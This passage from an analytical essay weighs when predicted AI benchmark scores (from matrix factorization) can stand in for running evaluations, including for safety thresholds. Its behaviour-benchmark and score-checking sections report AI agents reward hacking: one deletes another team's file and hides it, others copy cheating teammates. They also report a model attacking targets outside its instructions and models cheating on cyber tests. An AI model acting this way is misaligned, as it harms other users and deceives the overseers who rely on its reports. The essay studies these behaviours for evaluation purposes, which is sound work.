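| 70 | 21% | $4,900 | 29% | $3,400 |
| 75 | 8% | $12,000 | 18% | $5,600 |
| 85 | 0.6% | $160,000 | 5% | $21,000 |

If the new model is stronger than those in the matrix, the error could easily be 50% larger than estimated. This would barely change the chance of reaching 65, but it would make reaching 85 more than seven times as likely. Skipping looks safest when the threshold is far from the prediction, but the chance of reaching such a threshold is also the most sensitive to the error estimate. Heavy tails also make distant scores more likely. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the standard deviation still 9.0, the chance of reaching 85 nearly doubles to 1.2%, while the chance of reaching 70 falls to 12%.

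The rule treats all wrong decisions as equally bad, but rejecting a model that would have scored 71 usually does less harm than rejecting one that would have scored 90. Suppose the loss is $1,000 for every point the true score is above the threshold. The expected loss from skipping the evaluation is then about $1,040 for a threshold of 70 and $19 for a threshold of 85. If the evaluation costs $1,000, it is barely worth running at the threshold of 70 and not worth running at 85.

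The rule also assumes that running the benchmark reveals the model's true score, but a run only estimates it. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards for professional tasks, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 68.6% on its agent benchmark, plus or minus 4.9 points. A team with a threshold of 70% would pay for the full benchmark and still not know whether the model's true score is above the threshold. When the threshold is very close to the true score, running the benchmark is worth less than the rule implies.

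### What a prediction is worth in questions

Running part of the benchmark is often better than either running all of it or skipping it. To compare a prediction with a sample, the team can work out how many random questions would give the same error. If a model would get a share p of the questions right, a sample of n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so a standard error of s takes

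n = p(1 − p) / s²

questions. For the prediction of 62.6 ± 9.0, this is 0.626 × 0.374 / 0.09² = 29 questions. The earlier figure of 54 questions for BenchPress comes from the same formula, with p = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 4.6 / 0.674 = 6.8 points. It assumes Gaussian errors, so it is generous.

Fewer random questions are needed to match the prediction's precision when the model's score is near 0% or 100%. If the model would score 90%, 11 questions give a standard error of 9 points. Short benchmarks also need fewer questions, because the sample makes up much of the benchmark. On a benchmark with 70 tasks, 21 random tasks estimate the full score as precisely as the prediction of 62.6 does.

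On an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark, 29 questions cost so little that the team should run them. It can then combine the sample score with the prediction. If the sample score is also about 63%, the combined estimate has a standard error of 6.4 points, and the chance of reaching 70% falls from 21% to 12%.

On an agent benchmark, 29 tasks would cost about $770 at Claude Fable 5.2's average price, so the free prediction is worth having. It is also worth having when people have to mark the answers. If an expert charges $100 an hour and spends an hour on each answer, a sample of 29 costs $2,900. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research, and they acknowledge that this takes more work than most standard benchmarks. There were only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026,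 *The Epoch Brief*), too few for a sample of 29.

Sometimes a team can't run any of the benchmark's questions, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model or the benchmark's owner keeps the questions private to prevent models from training on them. The rule doesn't apply in these cases because the team can't choose to run the evaluation, and a prediction is the only estimate available.

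### Checkpoints and shortlists

While training a model, developers save copies of it, called checkpoints, and test them to see whether the model is still improving. Smola points out that the cost of evaluation recurs for every checkpoint and every ablation (a version of the model that leaves out one ingredient to show what it contributes). Mistakes at this stage usually do little harm, because the team can still notice a problem at the next checkpoint.

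Predictions may also be more accurate for changes between checkpoints than for the scores themselves. If a model does worse on a benchmark than its factors imply, the next checkpoint probably will too, so most of the error cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other. Suppose the errors for two checkpoints each have a standard deviation of 9 points and a correlation of 0.9. The error in the predicted change then has a standard deviation of 9 × √(2 × 0.1) = 4.0 points. Running the benchmark at one checkpoint also improves later predictions. If the model scores 6 points below its prediction, the team can subtract most of those 6 points from the predictions for the next few checkpoints.

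Prediction fails if training changes something that the probe benchmarks don't measure. A new batch of data might damage the model's handling of long documents without changing its maths and science scores, and the predicted long-document score would then stay the same. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention checkpoints as a reason for predicting scores, but they tested BenchPress on released models, so its accuracy on half-trained ones is unknown. It seems sensible to predict the scores of most checkpoints and run the full set of benchmarks every so often. For an ablation, the team should at least run the benchmark most closely related to whatever it removed.

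Predicted scores are also useful for shortlisting. Suppose three candidates have predicted scores of 75, 62.6 and 45, each with an independent error of 9.0 points. The difference between two predictions has a standard deviation of 9.0 × √2 = 12.7 points. The second model has about a one-in-six chance of being better than the first, and the third has less than a 1% chance. The team can drop the third and evaluate the other two.

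### Ranking models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how often BenchPress puts two models in the right order. They hid half of each model's scores, replaced them with predictions, and compared pairs of models on the same benchmark where at least one of the two scores was a prediction. The table shows the median share of correctly ordered pairs across benchmarks.

| Minimum true gap (points) | Pairs | Right order |
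|---|---|---|
| None (ties excluded) | 589,830 | 83.8% |
| 1 | 561,283 | 86.3% |
| 2 | 531,498 | 88.0% |
| 5 | 454,090 | 92.1% |

The first and last rows imply much lower accuracy for the roughly 136,000 pairs that are less than five points apart. If the percentages applied to all pairs together, BenchPress would order about 494,000 pairs correctly, including 418,000 that are at least five points apart. That leaves 76,000 correct out of the 136,000 close pairs, or 56%, which is little better than chance. The calculation is rough because medians across benchmarks don't add up exactly, but it suggests that BenchPress can't be used to tell which of two similar models is better.

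The 92.1% also comes from a fairly easy test. With half of the scores hidden, about two thirds of the pairs include one real score, and the models vary so widely that the stronger one is obvious in many pairs. A team choosing between two leading models, with no real scores for either on the target benchmark, will probably be wrong more often.

### Publishing a score

A predicted score shouldn't appear in a table of results as if it were a measurement. Readers compare published scores closely. The top two models on Mercor's agent benchmark are 2.0 points apart, while BenchPress's 90% intervals are about 27 points wide. Skipping the evaluation also saves little compared with the trouble of correcting a published score. A team that does publish a prediction should label it as one and give the interval and the date of the matrix.

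Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that if a benchmark is noisy or badly made, BenchPress will faithfully predict its bad scores. Such flaws may be common. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI graded four benchmarks in October 2026 and found one sound and three flawed, and it lacked the information to judge four others. Someone who runs a flawed benchmark and reads the answers has a chance of finding the flaw.

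### Clearing a safety threshold

L can be very large for evaluations used to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. If wrongly clearing a model would cost $100 million, even a 0.64% chance of error has an expected cost of about $640,000, far more than almost any benchmark costs to run. That probability also comes from the tail of the distribution, where the estimate is least reliable.

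A recent cyber test shows how wrong such a prediction could be. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) examines whether models could find and exploit a route by themselves, with their cyber safeguards off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. A prediction based only on GPT-5.6 Sol's zero in that column would have been zero for both newer models.

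A low prediction shouldn't count as clearance to skip the evaluation, but predictions can still be useful as early warnings. If a prediction is near or above the threshold, the team has a reason to test the model sooner and prepare safeguards, and a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary test.

### Differences that overall strength hides

Sometimes the team wants to know the residual itself, which all these uses treat as error. Two models can be equally strong overall and still differ on the task that matters to a particular user.

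Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, using 206 new tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A company that chose a coding model by its overall score could therefore pick the wrong one. Matrix factorization can improve on a single index here because a second factor can represent a tendency to be better at coding, but this helps only if the new model's known scores reveal that tendency.

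The gap can be larger for work that no benchmark measures well. In the October 2026 test by Hong, Burnham and Bye, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% of the marks. A month later, Hong (2026) tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The two newer models roughly tie on the Capabilities Index, so someone predicting the November results from the index, or from the October tie, would have expected no gap.

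With only 11 tasks, part of the 17-point gap could be luck. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, its average would have a standard error of 9 points, and the gap would be just under two standard errors. The test also compares real work with a single index rather than with a prediction from a full row of scores. BenchPress might have done better, but it would have needed a column for this kind of work.

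Such columns are rare. Hong and colleagues explain that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to mark, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. If nearly all the columns in a matrix come from such benchmarks, the latent factors describe how good models are at easily marked tasks. More data of the same kind would not show how well those factors predict performance on other tasks.

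### Safety and behaviour benchmarks

Most columns in a score matrix measure a model's capabilities. Behaviour benchmarks test whether it tends to cheat, flatter the user or help with dangerous requests, and there is less reason to expect these scores to rise and fall with general capability.

The security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a benchmark of reward hacking, which means cheating to pass a check instead of doing the task. The benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

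Overall strength doesn't explain these differences very well. Claude Fable 5.2 roughly ties with GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's index, but it cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). That is five times Astra's rate, though both rates are low. The developer seems to matter, since the seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it isn't a reliable guide either. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

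There is little direct evidence on whether capability scores predict behaviour scores. In the BenchPress matrix, a benchmark listed only as "Safety" has one of the five lowest loadings on the general capability factor. This suggests that its scores are less closely linked to general capability than most benchmark scores are, but it is only one benchmark, and the loadings come from a matrix whose entries are mostly predictions. Low loadings are also not limited to behaviour benchmarks, since MathArena Apex, a very hard maths benchmark, is among the lowest five.

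Gray Swan's 20 models are enough to detect only a fairly strong correlation between capability and cheating, because it has to be about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation of 0.44 reduces the prediction error by only 10%, so a capability score could be significantly correlated with cheating and still be nearly useless for predicting how often a particular model cheats.

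One behaviour test may not predict another. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its instructions more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI reports that on computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, GPT-6 Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model it tested. The results are compatible because the tasks and comparison models differed. Still, a matrix that included scores from one of these tests would be a poor basis for predicting scores on the other.

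A single model may cheat at different rates in different settings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a column contains cheating rates for agents working alone, the rate that factorization predicts could be far too low for agents working in a team.

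So skipping behaviour benchmarks is a poor way to save money. Running only a small sample doesn't help much either when the behaviour is rare. An agent that doesn't cheat in 29 runs could still have a true cheating rate of nearly 10%, more than ten times GPT-6.2 Astra's.

### Checking reported scores

Predictions are also useful for checking scores that have already been reported. A tester can hide each reported score in turn, predict it from the rest of the matrix, and look at the residual. A very large residual may mean something is wrong with the score.

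Suppose the prediction is 62.6 ± 9.0 and the developer reports 92. The difference is 29.4 points, or 3.3 standard deviations. There are several possible explanations:

- The benchmark's questions were in the model's training data. This is called contamination, and it lets the model repeat answers it has already seen.
- The model cheated. AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five did, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.
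- Somebody copied the score wrongly, or took it from another version of the benchmark.
- The model really is unusually good at this kind of task.

A tester can't tell from the residual alone what caused it, and it may be due to chance. If the errors were Gaussian, a matrix with 2,604 scores would contain about three residuals this large even if every score were correct. With the heavier-tailed distribution, there would be about 28. A tester should therefore use residuals to decide which scores to check first. To check for contamination, for example, the tester can run the model on new questions of the same kind. If the score drops to around 63, the model was probably trained on the old questions.

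The method works best when the fault affects only one score. If a developer trained a model on the questions from all the maths benchmarks, its maths scores would be consistently too high. The fit would attribute them to strong maths ability, and the residuals could be small. If every model was trained on a benchmark's questions, the column's average absorbs most of the effect.

All of this requires a real score to compare with the prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give this as one reason to keep running benchmarks, along with finding out where a model fails and how it performs on new kinds of data.

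### If people stop measuring

Every prediction relies on scores from evaluations that somebody paid to run. A team that skips an evaluation saves its full cost, but the matrix then lacks a score that would have improved predictions for everyone else. If most teams skip the expensive benchmarks, those columns will contain only scores from old models, and BenchPress is less accurate when trained on those.

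It would be worse if predictions entered the matrix as measured scores. Suppose two benchmarks have a true correlation of 0.7, and half of the scores on the second are predictions from the first. These predictions lie exactly on the regression line, so they have no scatter. The correlation in the matrix rises to

0.7 / √(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7²) = 0.81

If the fit includes predicted scores, the prediction error for a benchmark with a spread of 15 points appears to fall from 10.7 points to 7.6 without any new information. Prediction intervals based on this fit would be too narrow, and the next team would be more confident in skipping the evaluation. Predicted scores should therefore be labeled in the matrix and left out of the fit.

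Relying on a few probe benchmarks also gives developers a reason to train for them. If five scores stand in for 133, raising those five makes a model look better on all of the benchmarks. Training for the probes would change how their scores relate to the others, so the predictions would be too high. Evaluators could detect this only by running the other benchmarks.

One remedy is for a group of developers to agree to run a random tenth of the model-benchmark pairs that they would otherwise skip. They could then measure how accurate the predictions are on such pairs, which a test on published scores can't do. Since each pair would have a known 1-in-10 chance of being run, they could weight the errors correctly without guessing the probabilities. If the runs were equally expensive, the developers would still save 90% of the cost of running all those pairs.
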